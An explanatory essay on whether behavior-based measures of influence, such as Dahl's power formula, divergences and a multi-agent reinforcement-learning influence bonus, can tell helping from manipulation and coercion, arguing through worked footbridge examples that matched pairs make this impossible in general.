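# Can Behavior-Based Measures of Influence Separate Helping, Manipulating and Coercing?

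## How is influence measured by a change in behavior?

A behavior-based measure of influence quantifies how much one agent changes what another agent does. Political scientists have used such measures since the 1950s to compare the power of senators and presidents, and AI researchers have more recently used them to train software agents that act in groups. The mathematics varies, but the measures all compare what someone does when influenced with what the same person does otherwise. For example, a fire alarm that empties a building gets a high value, while a poster that nobody acts on gets zero.

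Behavior is an appealing basis for measuring influence because an observer can count it but mostly has to guess at motives and beliefs. However, people change each other's behavior in morally very different ways. A doctor's honest advice, a salesman's lie and a mugger's threat all make someone act differently, and an observer may not be able to tell them apart by the size of the change.

The influencer is the person or system whose act or message changes the behavior of another person or system, called the target. The target's behavior distribution is the probability that the target takes each available action. The baseline is that distribution without the influence.

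### Dahl's measure of power

The best-known measure of this kind comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who tried to turn an everyday idea of power into a formula in *The Concept of Power* (1957). The idea is that the power of one person, A, over another, B, depends on how far A can get B to act differently from how B would have acted anyway. If a man on a street corner commands passing drivers to keep to the right, they will all do so, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman does have some power over drivers if they turn on his order at a junction where traffic normally goes straight on.

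Dahl expressed the difference with two probabilities. Let p1 be the probability that the target gives a certain response when the influencer performs a certain act, and p2 the probability of the same response when the influencer does not perform it. The amount of power is then

M = p1 − p2

where the letter stands for *Macht*, the German word for power. In one of his illustrations, the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for it on national television and 0.1 if he does not. The appeal has an M of 0.3.

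In his fuller example, a student named Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. His teacher politely asks him to read it, and the chance stays at one in a hundred, so the request has an M of zero. The teacher then threatens to fail him if he does not. Nothing else in Jones's situation changes, and his chance of reading the book rises to 99 in 100. The threat has an M of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. This is close to the maximum of 1, which requires an act that always produces a response that would otherwise never occur.

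M can also be negative. Dahl imagines a son who would stay home on Saturday, but goes swimming if his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), the political scientist William Riker describes such negative power as a spite reaction, and adds that a father who knows about the spite can exploit it by ordering the opposite of what he wants.

Dahl held that a full statement about power should give its base, means, scope and amount. In the case of Jones, the base is the teacher's right to fail him, the means is the threat, the scope is Jones's holiday reading, and the amount, M, is 0.98. For a president facing Congress, Dahl's list of means includes promises of patronage, threats of a veto and charm. Whether a senator gave way to charm or to a threat matters morally, but that difference belongs to the means, and M is the same either way if the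 probabilities are the same. Dahl thought research on bases and means was indispensable, but he held that a comparison of two actors' power is, strictly speaking, a comparison of the responses they can evoke.

He also stated explicitly that M is "independent of the intent of A". A researcher has to decide which response counts as the positive direction, and can base that decision on the influencer's aims or on other criteria.

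Later writers disagreed about whether the concept behind the formula covers accidental influence. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the sociologist Steven Lukes thinks it does and is therefore too broad. Baldwin replies that "getting" someone to do something implies a purpose in ordinary English. He may well be right about the verb, but the two probabilities in M don't measure purpose, and Dahl's remark about intent is about the measure. Dahl added the influencer's preferences to his definition in the third edition of his textbook *Modern Political Analysis* (1976). According to Baldwin, the main benefit was that this made it easier to deal with anticipated reactions, where people adjust to what a powerful person would want before that person has asked for anything.

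Estimating M is harder than defining it. Dahl, James March and David Nasatir ranked 34 US senators by their influence on foreign policy and tax votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the senator's vote instead. Dahl called the flaw in this method the problem of the chameleon. A senator who always correctly guesses how the majority will vote, and votes that way, ranks at the top without changing anyone's vote. The difference between p1 and p2 measures influence only if the influencer's act produces it, which is why Dahl stipulated that nothing else relevant in Jones's surroundings had changed.

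Riker compared M with four other early formal definitions of power and found at least four distinct meanings of "power" among the five. One of these definitions, by the sociologist Georg Karlsson, measures the gap between the best and worst rewards that the influencer can bring about for the target, rather than the target's behavior.

### Distances between behavior distributions

M tracks one response at a time. When the target has many options, we need a number for the change in the whole distribution of behavior. Statisticians have many such measures, called divergences. In what follows, P is the distribution with the influence, Q is the baseline distribution, and P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of action a under each.

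Total variation distance adds up the changes in probability over all actions, ignoring their signs, and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

The sum is halved because it counts each shift in probability twice, once where an action gains it and once where another loses it. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, note that the result always lies between 0 and 1. They also interpret it as the smallest possible probability that two outcomes, one drawn from each distribution, differ. In Dahl's Senate example, the probability of a yes rises by 0.3 and the probability of a no falls by 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. At least 30 percent of the time, therefore, the Senate acts differently with the appeal than it would have without it. With only two actions, total variation distance is the absolute value of M, so the son who goes swimming out of spite and a son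 who obeys can get the same value.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, works with ratios of probabilities:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ (P(a) / Q(a))

Each action contributes its new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and these contributions are added together. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. For the Senate, the sum is 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 bits.

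Edward Witten's *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) explains divergence through an observer who believes that Q describes the world when P does. As observations accumulate, they become less probable under the observer's theory, at a rate given by the divergence. At 0.45 bits, each further vote in a long series multiplies that probability by roughly 0.73. If an influence has a high divergence, an outsider would therefore quickly notice that the target no longer behaves as before.

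Unlike M, this divergence is asymmetric and has no upper limit. Swapping the two Senate distributions changes its value to 0.33 bits. If the influence brings about an action that had a baseline probability of exactly zero, the divergence is infinite, even if the action remains rare.

Total variation distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence are both f-divergences. Gibbs and Su give the general form as Σ Q(a) f(P(a)/Q(a)), where f is a convex function. Choosing f(x) = |x − 1|/2 gives total variation distance, and f(x) = x log x gives Kullback-Leibler divergence. Once f is chosen, the result depends only on the two lists of probabilities, P and Q.

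Mutual information answers a slightly different question: how much does one learn, on average, about one variable by observing another? Witten introduces it with Alice, who sends letters over a noisy telephone line, and Bob, who sometimes mishears them. The mutual information is the number of bits about Alice's message that Bob gains per letter. To measure influence, put the influencer's act m in Alice's place and the target's action a in Bob's:

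I(m; a) = Σ p(m, a) log₂ (p(m, a) / (p(m) p(a)))

Here p(m, a) is the probability that the act and the action occur together, and p(m) p(a) is what that probability would be if they were independent. Witten shows that mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual joint distribution and p(m) p(a). It is zero only when the act and the action are independent, which is also when Dahl's M is zero.

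Unlike M, the formula requires knowing how often the influencer acts. If the president appeals in half of all cases, the Senate votes yes a quarter of the time overall, and the mutual information is about 0.09 bits. If he appeals in only one case out of ten, the mutual information drops to about 0.04 bits, although each appeal is just as effective. The same calculations for Jones give much larger numbers.

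| | Senate (0.1 to 0.4) | Jones (0.01 to 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence of influenced from baseline | 0.45 bits | 6.50 bits |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence of baseline from influenced | 0.33 bits | 6.50 bits |
| Mutual information, influencer acts in half of cases | 0.09 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Mutual information, influencer acts in a tenth of cases | 0.04 bits | 0.41 bits |

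A behavior-only measure depends only on the target's behavior distributions with and without the influence. M and the f-divergences fit this definition. Mutual information fits it once we also specify how often the influencer performs each act, which is a fact about the influencer's behavior.

### Influence between artificial agents

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) used a measure of this sort to train software agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The researchers added a bonus to that reward whenever an agent's action changed what other agents were about to do, hoping the agents would learn to coordinate.

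The computation starts from the influencer's actual act m and the situation s as the target perceives it. It takes the target's action probabilities given that act, p(a | m, s). It then replaces m with other acts that the influencer might have taken, works out the target's probabilities for each, and averages them, giving each act a weight equal to its probability. The result is an average distribution:

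p(a | s) = Σ p(m′ | s) p(a | m′, s), summed over every act m′ open to the influencer

The influence of the actual act is the divergence of its own distribution from this average:

c(m) = Σ p(a | m, s) log₂ (p(a | m, s) / p(a | s)), summed over the target's actions

The bonus is the sum of these values over all targets. Jaques and colleagues also tried divergences other than Kullback-Leibler, but the choice made little difference to their results.

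Dahl compared an act with its absence, whereas this formula's baseline is the average over everything the influencer might have done, including the act itself. If Jones's teacher threatens him in half of all cases, the average chance that he reads the book is 0.5, and threat and silence each score 0.92 bits. If the teacher threatens him only one time in ten, the average chance falls to 0.108. The threat then scores 3.10 bits and silence 0.11, because the effect of a rare act differs more from the average.

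The average of those two scores, weighted by how often each act occurs, is 0.1 × 3.10 + 0.9 × 0.11, or about 0.41 bits. This equals the mutual information in the last row of the table, and a few lines of algebra show why.

1. Take the average influence over all the influencer's acts, each weighted by its probability. This is Σ p(m | s) c(m).
2. Write out c(m). The average becomes a sum over every combination of act and action, in which each term is p(m | s) p(a | m, s) times the logarithm of p(a | m, s) / p(a | s).
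3. The probability of an act, times the probability of an action given that act, is the probability of the two together. So the weight in front of each logarithm is p(m, a | s).
4. Inside the logarithm, multiply the top and the bottom of the fraction by p(m | s). Its value does not change, but it now reads p(m, a | s) / (p(m | s) p(a | s)).

The remaining expression is the formula for mutual information, with the situation s held fixed. Over many rounds, the bonus therefore rewards an agent, on average, for making its own acts and the target's actions informative about each other.

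Jaques and colleagues still preferred to calculate the bonus act by act, because mutual information is symmetric and cannot show who influenced whom, while c(m) gives the effect of one particular act in one direction. Swapping acts also deals with Dahl's chameleon, a senator who copies the majority. His votes have high mutual information with the majority's in the voting record, but if his vote is changed and everything else stays the same, the majority still votes the same way, so his influence is zero.

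### Helping, manipulation and coercion

None of these formulas accounts for whether the influence was welcome, honest or forced. Helping, manipulating and coercing need at least working definitions before anyone can ask whether a measure could separate them.

Helping is influence that serves the target's own aims through true information or through support the target could knowingly accept. For example, a doctor helps when she tells a patient about a real side effect and the patient changes drugs.

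Manipulation is influence that works by misleading the target or by exploiting a weakness in how the target decides. Its exact definition is disputed. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) reviews several accounts, including ones that define it by deception, concealment or bad reasons.

Coercion is influence by threatening to make the target worse off unless they comply. Jones's teacher coerces him into reading the book, even if the book is good for him.

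Noggle points out that Dahl's definition of power covers rational persuasion, manipulation, coercion and physical force. Dahl still thought the distinctions between them mattered. According to Bruce Stinebrickner, his co-author on the sixth edition of *Modern Political Analysis*, the textbook separates seven forms of influence, including persuasion, manipulation, inducement and coercion. The word "power" also doesn't imply harm. Lukes's 1974 definition required harm to the target's interests, but Baldwin notes that Lukes dropped this requirement in 2005, citing seat belts, teaching and parenting as examples of power that can benefit the people subject to it.

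A measure that distinguishes helping, manipulating and coercing would be useful because the differences are important. As Noggle says, it matters whether a government reaches a goal by coercion or by rational persuasion, and manipulating voters appears to undermine the consent on which a democracy's legitimacy depends. An auditor who could identify the kind of influence from behavior would not have to establish what the influencer intended, or wait for philosophers to agree on what manipulation is. A company that tests two versions of a message on its customers already has the distribution of behavior under each. A developer who trains agents with an influence bonus would like to give it only for helpful influence, since, as Jaques and colleagues concede, an agent may also be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way.

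## Which opposite kinds of influence can produce the same change in behavior?

Behavior can reveal whether influence was helpful or harmful only if the two change behavior differently. They often do, since a death threat usually changes what people do more than a polite request does. But two acts of influence can differ morally and still change the target's behavior distribution in exactly the same way, in which case they form a matched pair.

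Suppose a walker is on a path to a footbridge. If nobody influences her, she turns back before the bridge with probability 0.2, perhaps because it starts to rain. After she receives a certain message, she turns back with probability 0.9.

Turning back gains 0.7 in probability and walking on loses 0.7, so the total variation distance is 0.7. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the influenced distribution from the baseline is

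0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.95 − 0.30 = 1.65 bits

If half the walkers get the message and the other half get silence, 55 percent turn back overall. The distribution of actions after the message diverges from the overall distribution by 0.42 bits, and the distribution after silence diverges by 0.37 bits. The mutual information between message and action is the average of the two, about 0.40 bits.

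None of these values depends on what the message was about, whether it was true or who sent it, so they apply to both members of each of these pairs:

| One influence | The other influence | The fact that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| A true warning that the bridge is unsafe | A false warning in the same words | The state of the world |
| An app reminder to someone who asked for it | The same reminder to someone trying to quit the app | The target's aims |
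| A warning of a natural danger | A threat to cause an equal harm | Who brings the harm about |
| A sincere warning | A lie that happens to be true | The speaker's belief and intention |

### A true and a false warning

An innkeeper owns the last house before a bridge. He inspects the bridge and puts up a printed sign reading "Bridge unsafe". In one version, the supports have rotted and he wants to prevent an accident. In the other, the bridge is sound and he wants walkers to turn around and eat at his inn. A walker can't see the supports from the path, and she meets nobody who has just crossed.

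Here the match is exact. Her decision can depend only on things that reach her, such as the sign, the weather, her mood and her general trust in signs. The condition of the supports could reach her only through the sign, and the sign is the same in both versions. Let a be her action, m the sign, h everything else that she knows, feels or notices, and w the state of the bridge. Then

p(a | m, h, w) = p(a | m, h)

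Once the sign and the walker's state are fixed, the state of the bridge does not affect what she does. An experienced hiker who has seen many outdated signs might turn back with a probability of only 0.5, but that probability would be the same whether the sign was true or false.

The true warning and the lie match exactly only if she can't see for herself whether the bridge is rotten, either with or without the sign. Suppose the rot were visible from the path and made her turn back with probability 0.6 even without a warning. If the sign still raised this to 0.9, the true warning would have a total variation distance of 0.3, while the lie about the sound bridge would still have 0.7. The honest innkeeper would then appear to have less influence because he told her something she could partly see for herself.

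The match is also limited to her choice at the sign. Later outcomes can differ greatly, since a walker who ignores the true warning may fall through the bridge.

### The same reminder for two people

Players of a phone game collect a daily reward at particular places, including the square of the village where the path begins. Half an hour before the reward expires, the company that runs the game sends them a reminder. Our walker asked for it because she collects the rewards with her daughter and tends to forget about them on long walks. Another player has gone walking to get away from the game. The company sends him the reminder too, even though he has written to say that he wants to quit.

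Each of them turns back toward the village with probability 0.2 without the reminder and 0.9 with it, but for nearly opposite reasons. She had planned to turn back and usually forgets, so the reminder helps her do what she intended. He had resolved to walk on and usually does so without the reminder, but when he turns back, it is because the deadline overcomes his resolve.

Unlike with the two signs, identical words don't guarantee identical behavior here, because the two players want different things, and what people want normally affects what they do. A match requires two players whose probabilities happen to agree. Such a pair is plausible in a game with a million players, since many of them will respond to a reminder about equally strongly for different reasons.

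It is a familiar idea in philosophy that the same tactic can be innocent or manipulative depending on the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of making someone feel guilty about what she plans to do. This is a standard manipulative tactic, but it may not be manipulation if the plan is seriously immoral.

Whether the reminder manipulates the man who wants to quit depends on the definition. Under the philosopher Joel Rudinow's definition, which the encyclopedia quotes, influence is manipulation if it works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. The company knows about this player's weakness from his letter, so its reminder plausibly qualifies. If the company had sent the same reminder without knowing anything about him, it would have affected him the same way but been harder to call manipulation.

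The political theorist Robert Goodin has a stricter test, which Noggle reviews. Manipulation must be deceptive and must also go against the target's "putative will". The reward really does expire in half an hour, so a truthful reminder fails the first condition. For the second, Noggle explains the putative will as the decision the target would have made without the manipulation. Both players would probably have walked on. If that is all we know about their will, both reminders go against it, including the one the woman requested. To tell the reminders apart, we have to know what each player is trying to achieve, which their baseline behavior doesn't reveal.

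### A natural danger and a threat

A threat and a warning can also share their wording. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick, describes someone who shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" The speaker means that he will shoot. The hearer notices a rock hanging dangerously overhead, takes the shout for a warning, and stands still. The speaker gets what he wanted, but he hasn't coerced the hearer, who stopped only to avoid the rock. Nozick therefore added the condition that the target must know about the threat.

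The comparison is clearest if the walker understands both messages correctly. In one, a ranger warns her that falling rocks beyond the bridge could break her leg. In the other, a man with a club threatens to break her leg if she goes any further. In both cases she can avoid the injury by going no further, but the man would cause it himself.

This difference is central to the concept of coercion. Kiener notes in *Coercion* that almost all theorists assume that only a person or a group can coerce, and that circumstances cannot. The rocks may leave the walker with as little real choice as the club does, but neither the rocks nor the ranger coerces her. One of Nozick's conditions for coercion, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, is that the influencer claims he will bring about the unwelcome consequence himself, which the ranger does not do.

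A speaker can be giving only a warning even if he would cause the harm himself. Suppose the bridge's owner plans to take it down this evening whatever anyone does, and tells the walker that she won't be able to get home if she crosses. He would strand her, but he isn't taking the bridge down to punish her for crossing. The handout describes a similar case, in which an employer announces that he will close his business if the workers elect a union. If he would rather stay open but has committed himself to closing in order to deter them, he is making a threat. If he would close anyway and only wants to inform them, he is giving a warning. If he would close anyway but announces it to deter them, it is disputed whether he is making a threat. The man with the club is more clearly making a threat, because his only reason to break the walker's leg would be her refusal to turn back.

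The probabilities don't automatically match here, because the walker knows whether she is dealing with rocks or with a man and may respond differently even though the injury is the same. She might plead with the man, call the police or wait until he goes home. She might also walk on out of defiance, like the son in Dahl's example who goes swimming because his father asks him to stay. A threat can even be self-defeating. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, the philosopher Scott Anderson gives the example of a threat to pick someone's pocket, which mostly gives the target a chance to guard her wallet.

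To match the two effects, we have to adjust the stakes, which we can do by keeping the injury the same and changing how likely the walker thinks it is. Suppose that every ten percentage points of likelihood double the odds that she turns back. Her odds start at 1 to 4 and have to reach 9 to 1, which is 36 times as high. The ranger achieves this if the walker thinks the rocks have about a 52 percent chance of breaking her leg. Now suppose that a threat also makes her stubborn, which halves the odds. The man then has to raise them by a factor of 72, which he does if she thinks there is about a 62 percent chance that he will use the club.

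The figures in this model are invented, but the method doesn't depend on them. If the walker's chance of turning back rises continuously from 0.2 when she ignores the threat to nearly 1 when she is certain he will carry it out, it must equal 0.9 somewhere in between. The man can influence how likely she thinks he is to carry it out in several ways. Anderson's conditions for a credible threat include whether the speaker seems able to carry it out, whether people like him have carried out such threats before, whether the target can evade or retaliate, and whether she can expect him to leave her alone if she complies. By all of these conditions, a man with a club on a lonely path is more credible than a man shouting from across a river.

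The two messages now differ in how likely the injury seems as well as in who would cause it, but the likelihood doesn't make the man's message a threat. He would still be threatening the walker if she put the chance of injury at 52 percent, although fewer walkers would then obey him.

### A lie that happens to be true

In the inn example, suppose the bridge is unsafe in both versions. In the first, the innkeeper has found the rot and puts up his sign to protect people. In the second, he hasn't looked at the bridge for years and believes it is sound, but puts up the same sign to get customers. The supports have since rotted, so what he tells the walker is true even though he is trying to deceive her.

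This match is exact for the same reason as the match between a true and a false sign. The walker is in the same state, reads the same words, and cannot check what the innkeeper believes. The example uses a printed sign because it has no tone of voice. If he spoke to her in person, the match would be exact only if he lied without giving himself away.

What the innkeeper believes and what is true can combine in four ways:

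| | He believes the bridge is unsafe | He believes the bridge is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is unsafe | Sincere warning | Lie that happens to be true |
| The bridge is safe | Honest mistake | Ordinary lie |

The walker turns back with probability 0.9 in all four cases. When the innkeeper had just inspected the bridge, his belief changed with its condition, so we were comparing a sincere warning with an ordinary lie. If the innkeeper's belief is outdated, we can change what he thinks while the bridge stays the same.

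Philosophers disagree about whether the lucky lie is manipulation. Many describe manipulation as trickery that gives the target a faulty belief, emotion or reason, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, they disagree about how to judge what is faulty. Claudia Mills judges from the influencer's point of view. In her account, a manipulator offers reasons that he knows to be bad, and the innkeeper thinks his warning is a bad reason to turn back. Jason Hanna argues for an objective standard, under which the case for calling the innkeeper a manipulator is weaker because the walker ends up with a true belief and an excellent reason to avoid the bridge. Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage of the word is inconsistent on this point.

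One of Anderson's footnotes also casts some doubt on whether such a lie always wrongs its target. In his example, a speaker falsely says that somebody will pay a large sum if the listener refrains from doing something. The listener refrains, and the speaker later decides to pay the money himself. Anderson finds it hard to see how the speaker has wronged the listener. His judgment is harder to apply to the innkeeper, because the speaker in the footnote makes his claim come true on purpose, while the innkeeper does nothing to weaken the bridge and never learns that he was right, so the walker owes her safety to luck. The innkeeper's conduct clearly differs between the two signs, but it's less clear that the lie that happened to be true wrongs the walker.

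### False reports, threats and bluffs

The phrase "fabricated threat" can mean either a false report of danger or a bluff. The innkeeper gives a false report if he invents a rockfall. The man with the club is bluffing if he demands that the walker turn back but wouldn't hit her. Both mislead her, but only the bluffer claims that he will hurt her himself.

The innkeeper could also invent a dangerous person, such as an armed robber waiting at the bridge. This is still a false report, because the innkeeper isn't claiming that he will attack anyone, though it sounds more like a threat than a story about rocks does. Anderson argues that it matters little which danger a liar picks. An invented natural disaster can put as much pressure on someone as an invented attacker, and Anderson sees no clear reason to think that lying about an attacker is worse.

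A threat is credible if its target has reason to take it seriously, so a bluff can be credible even though the speaker doesn't intend to carry it out. Anderson also counts speakers who haven't decided whether they would carry out the threat. If the walker can't tell a bluffer from a man who means it, she is equally likely to turn back for either, just as she is for an accurate sign and a deceptive one.

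Anderson thinks a bluffed threat is a different kind of wrong from a false report, roughly as robbery differs from fraud, although both involve a falsehood. Someone who credibly but falsely says he is about to attack a person may be guilty of assault, while someone who falsely says that somebody else is about to attack may not have committed any crime against the listener. In the terms used here, the false report is manipulation and the bluff is coercion, even if both raise the walker's chance of turning back from 0.2 to 0.9.

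A bluff can coerce under Nozick's conditions even if the bluffer would never do what he threatens, because the conditions require that the target find the threat credible, not that the speaker intend to carry it out. The handout accepts that a successful bluff coerces, with the odd consequence that the target was free to act all along and didn't know it. It is more tentative about mock threats, which someone makes as a joke or in an experiment and the target takes seriously. It sounds strange to say that someone was coerced when nobody was really coercing her.

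Kiener reports that most theorists think coercion succeeds only if the victim acts to avoid the threatened harm. If a robbery victim thinks the gun is a fake but hands over his money out of pity, the robber hasn't coerced him. Of a hundred walkers who meet the man with the club on the path, about ninety turn back, but some of them would have turned back anyway, and one or two may do so because they feel sorry for him. Counting who turned back doesn't separate these walkers from the ones who wanted to avoid being hit.

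### What has to be equal

A critic could conclude that matched pairs exist only in theory, because no two real situations are alike in every respect. For example, the ranger wears a uniform while the man carries a club, and the two players have different lives and different phones.

But a matched pair doesn't need two identical situations. For Dahl's M, total variation distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence, only the following have to be equal:

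- the list of actions that the observer counts, and the period in which they count them;
- the probability of each action without the influence;
- the probability of each action with the influence.

For mutual information, the influencers also have to send their messages equally often. A dishonest innkeeper who put up his sign for only a tenth of walkers would get about 0.14 bits instead of 0.40. He would get the same 0.40 bits if he lied more often, so the lower score doesn't identify him as a liar. With more than two possible messages, the target's probabilities after each message also have to match.

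The critic has a better point about the list of actions. If the observer records only whether a walker turns back, the ranger and the man with the club can have the same measured effect. If the observer also records whether she runs, argues or calls the police, the man will probably cause more calls than the rocks do. Further adjustments might make the effects equal again, but each added action makes this harder. The example of the signs at the bridge doesn't have this weakness, because everything the walker can notice is the same at an honest sign and a deceptive one. Each reaction she could have at the sign is therefore as likely in one case as in the other, however detailed the record.

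Even a near match can make the two signs hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose walkers turn back at the honest sign with probability 0.90 and at the lying sign with probability 0.89, because the liar's paint is a little faded. The total variation distances are 0.70 and 0.69, and the Kullback-Leibler divergences are 1.65 and 1.60 bits. Even if an observer watched a thousand walkers at each sign, chance alone would typically move the difference between the shares who turn back by about 0.014, which is more than the real difference of 0.01. If the liar repainted his sign more brightly than the honest innkeeper's, the lying sign could have the higher values.

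## Does a matched pair prove that no behavior-only measure can work?

A matched pair proves that no behavior-only measure can always tell helping apart from manipulation or coercion. Such a measure could still be useful, because it may be right about most cases.

### The proof

A behavior-only measure is a function of the influenced distribution P and the baseline Q. Its output, F(P, Q), can be a number, a list of numbers or a label such as "manipulation". The proof takes three steps:

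1. By definition, the two acts in a matched pair have the same P and the same Q.
2. A function has only one output for each input, so F(P, Q) is the same for both acts.
3. If one act is helping and the other is not, any verdict that rests only on F(P, Q) is wrong about one of them.

In the footbridge example, the input is just two probabilities, 0.9 with the sign and 0.2 without it. No formula applied to these numbers can show whether the bridge is rotten.

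The proof doesn't depend on what F is, so it covers total variation distance, Kullback-Leibler divergence, every other f-divergence and any measure invented later. Combining measures doesn't help, because an auditor who computes a hundred of them gets the same hundred values for the honest sign and the deceptive one.

A signed measure such as Dahl's M also shows the direction of the change, but it doesn't separate the honest sign from the lying one either. The researcher chooses which response counts as positive. M is +0.7 for both signs if that response is turning back, and −0.7 for both if it is walking on. In one of Dahl's examples, the positive response is that Congress defeats a bill, so M is positive for a president whose support makes bills more likely to fail. An auditor could separate the two signs by counting turning back as positive only where the bridge is unsafe. M would then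 be +0.7 for the honest sign and −0.7 for the lying sign, but it would no longer be a behavior-only measure, because the auditor would have to check the bridge.

The proof also applies to machine learning. Suppose a company trains a neural network on a million past cases that experts labeled as helping or manipulation, and gives it only the behavior distributions. The labels affect which function the network learns, but after training its output depends only on P and Q. If its output is partly random, it outputs "manipulation" with the same probability for both members of a matched pair. If it receives the choices of individual walkers instead of probabilities, any given record of choices is as likely at one sign as at the other, so the network flags both signs equally often in the long run.

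### What the proof assumes and leaves open

The proof assumes that matched pairs exist. The two signs at the bridge are an exact pair as long as the walker can't check the supports herself. A single pair is enough to refute the claim that a measure always works, but it doesn't show how common such pairs are.

The proof also assumes that the two acts differ morally. Someone who thinks a sign matters only for how many people it turns back would see no moral difference between the honest innkeeper and the liar, and the proof doesn't show that he is wrong. But to escape the conclusion, he would have to deny a moral difference in every matched pair, so arguing that the game company's reminder isn't manipulative wouldn't be enough.

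What remains possible is that behavior correlates with the kind of influence in ordinary data. Suppose an inspector has investigated 1,000 warning signs on mountain paths and found the following:

| | Honest signs | Lying signs |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance of turning back by more than 0.5 | 100 | 300 |
| Raises it by less | 540 | 60 |

If she calls every sign in the first row a lie and every sign in the second row honest, she is right about 840 of the 1,000. If she called them all honest, she would be right about only 640. These numbers are invented, but the proof doesn't rule them out. Her rule works because the liars on these paths happened to write alarming signs more often. If honest rangers began to write alarming signs too, the rule would become less accurate.

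### Errors no rule can avoid

How often a rule must fail depends on how common matched cases are and what share of them are helpful. Let q be the helpful share of all cases with a particular P and Q. A deterministic rule gives all these cases the same verdict. If the verdict is "helpful", the rule is wrong about a share 1 − q of them. If the verdict is "not helpful", it is wrong about a share q. Its error rate on these cases is therefore at least the smaller of the two shares, min(q, 1 − q). For example, if 70 percent of the cases are helpful, the rule must be wrong about at least 30 percent.

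Guessing at random doesn't improve on this. A rule that labels each case "helpful" with probability r has an average error rate of r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q, which always lies between q and 1 − q. With q = 0.7, labeling cases "helpful" 70 percent of the time gives an error rate of 42 percent, while labeling every case "helpful" gives 30 percent.

If we sort the cases into groups with identical inputs, the minimum error over all cases is the average of the smaller share in each group, weighted by group size. The inspector's two groups contain 40 and 60 percent of the signs, and the smaller shares are 25 and 10 percent. So the minimum is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16, which is the error rate of her rule. She could reduce the error by recording the size of each effect more precisely, until each group contains only signs with the same P and Q. After that, no further analysis of P and Q can reduce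 it.

These shares can also change in response to the rule. Suppose a liar's sign raises the chance that a walker turns back from 0.2 to 0.9, and he learns that the inspector flags any increase above 0.5. He can tone down the wording until the chance is only 0.69. He loses some customers, but the inspector no longer flags him. If 200 of the 300 liars with alarming signs did the same, the inspector would make 360 errors using her rule, as many as if she called every sign honest.

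The inspector could respond with a finer rule, but a liar can also copy an honest sign word for word. Where walkers can't check the facts, copying gives the liar an exact match without any measurement, an option the man with the club doesn't have.

### How much data separates a near match

Two acts rarely have exactly the same effect, so an auditor might hope to tell them apart by a small difference. In the example of the faded paint, with probabilities of 0.90 at the honest sign and 0.89 at the lying one, the total variation distance between the two influenced distributions, ε, is 0.01. Suppose an auditor stands at a sign that is equally likely to be either of the two. She watches n walkers who decide independently of one another, and then says which sign it is. However she decides, she will be wrong with probability at least

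(1 − nε) / 2

The derivation starts with a single walker. The auditor chooses which actions to count as evidence of a lie. She does better than a coin toss only to the extent that these actions are more probable at the lying sign than at the honest one. Total variation distance is the largest such difference for any set of actions, and here it is at most ε. She is therefore right with probability at most (1 + ε)/2 and wrong with probability at least (1 − ε)/2.

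For n walkers, the same reasoning applies to the whole record of what they did, with ε replaced by the distance between the two distributions of records. *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018), a paper about a model from statistical physics, shows that this distance is at most nε. Gibbs and Su's interpretation of total variation distance lets us pair each walker at the honest sign with one at the lying sign so that the two act differently with probability ε. The two records differ only if at least one of the n pairs acts differently, which has probability at most nε.

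After 20 walkers, the auditor is therefore wrong at least (1 − 0.2)/2 = 40 percent of the time. An exact calculation for these two signs shows that even the best test is wrong about 47 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

The limit is more accurate if the difference lies in a rare behavior. Suppose one walker in a hundred at the lying sign accuses the innkeeper of lying, which nobody does at the honest sign, and walkers otherwise behave as similarly as possible. The distance for a single walker is again 0.01, but the best test is now wrong about 41 percent of the time after 20 walkers. To cut the error to 5 percent, the auditor would need to watch about 230 walkers, compared with about 10,000 if the only difference is between 0.90 and 0.89.

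So ε alone doesn't determine how much data the auditor needs. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proves that the distance between whole records grows at most in proportion to nε and, while that distance is small, at least in proportion to √n · ε. He also proves that no estimate based only on the distances for single observations can close the gap between these bounds in general. According to *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026), the classical way to calculate how many observations are needed for a given reliability uses a different divergence, the Hellinger distance. That distance is much larger for the rare accusation than for the faded paint.

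With enough walkers, the auditor can separate any two signs that differ at all. At ε = 0.01, the formula no longer guarantees that she will make errors once she has watched 100 walkers. But the calculation assumes she already knows that 0.89 belongs to the liar. If she doesn't, ten thousand walkers at each sign will show her which sign is more effective, but not which innkeeper lied.

### Fairness tests that see only the statistics

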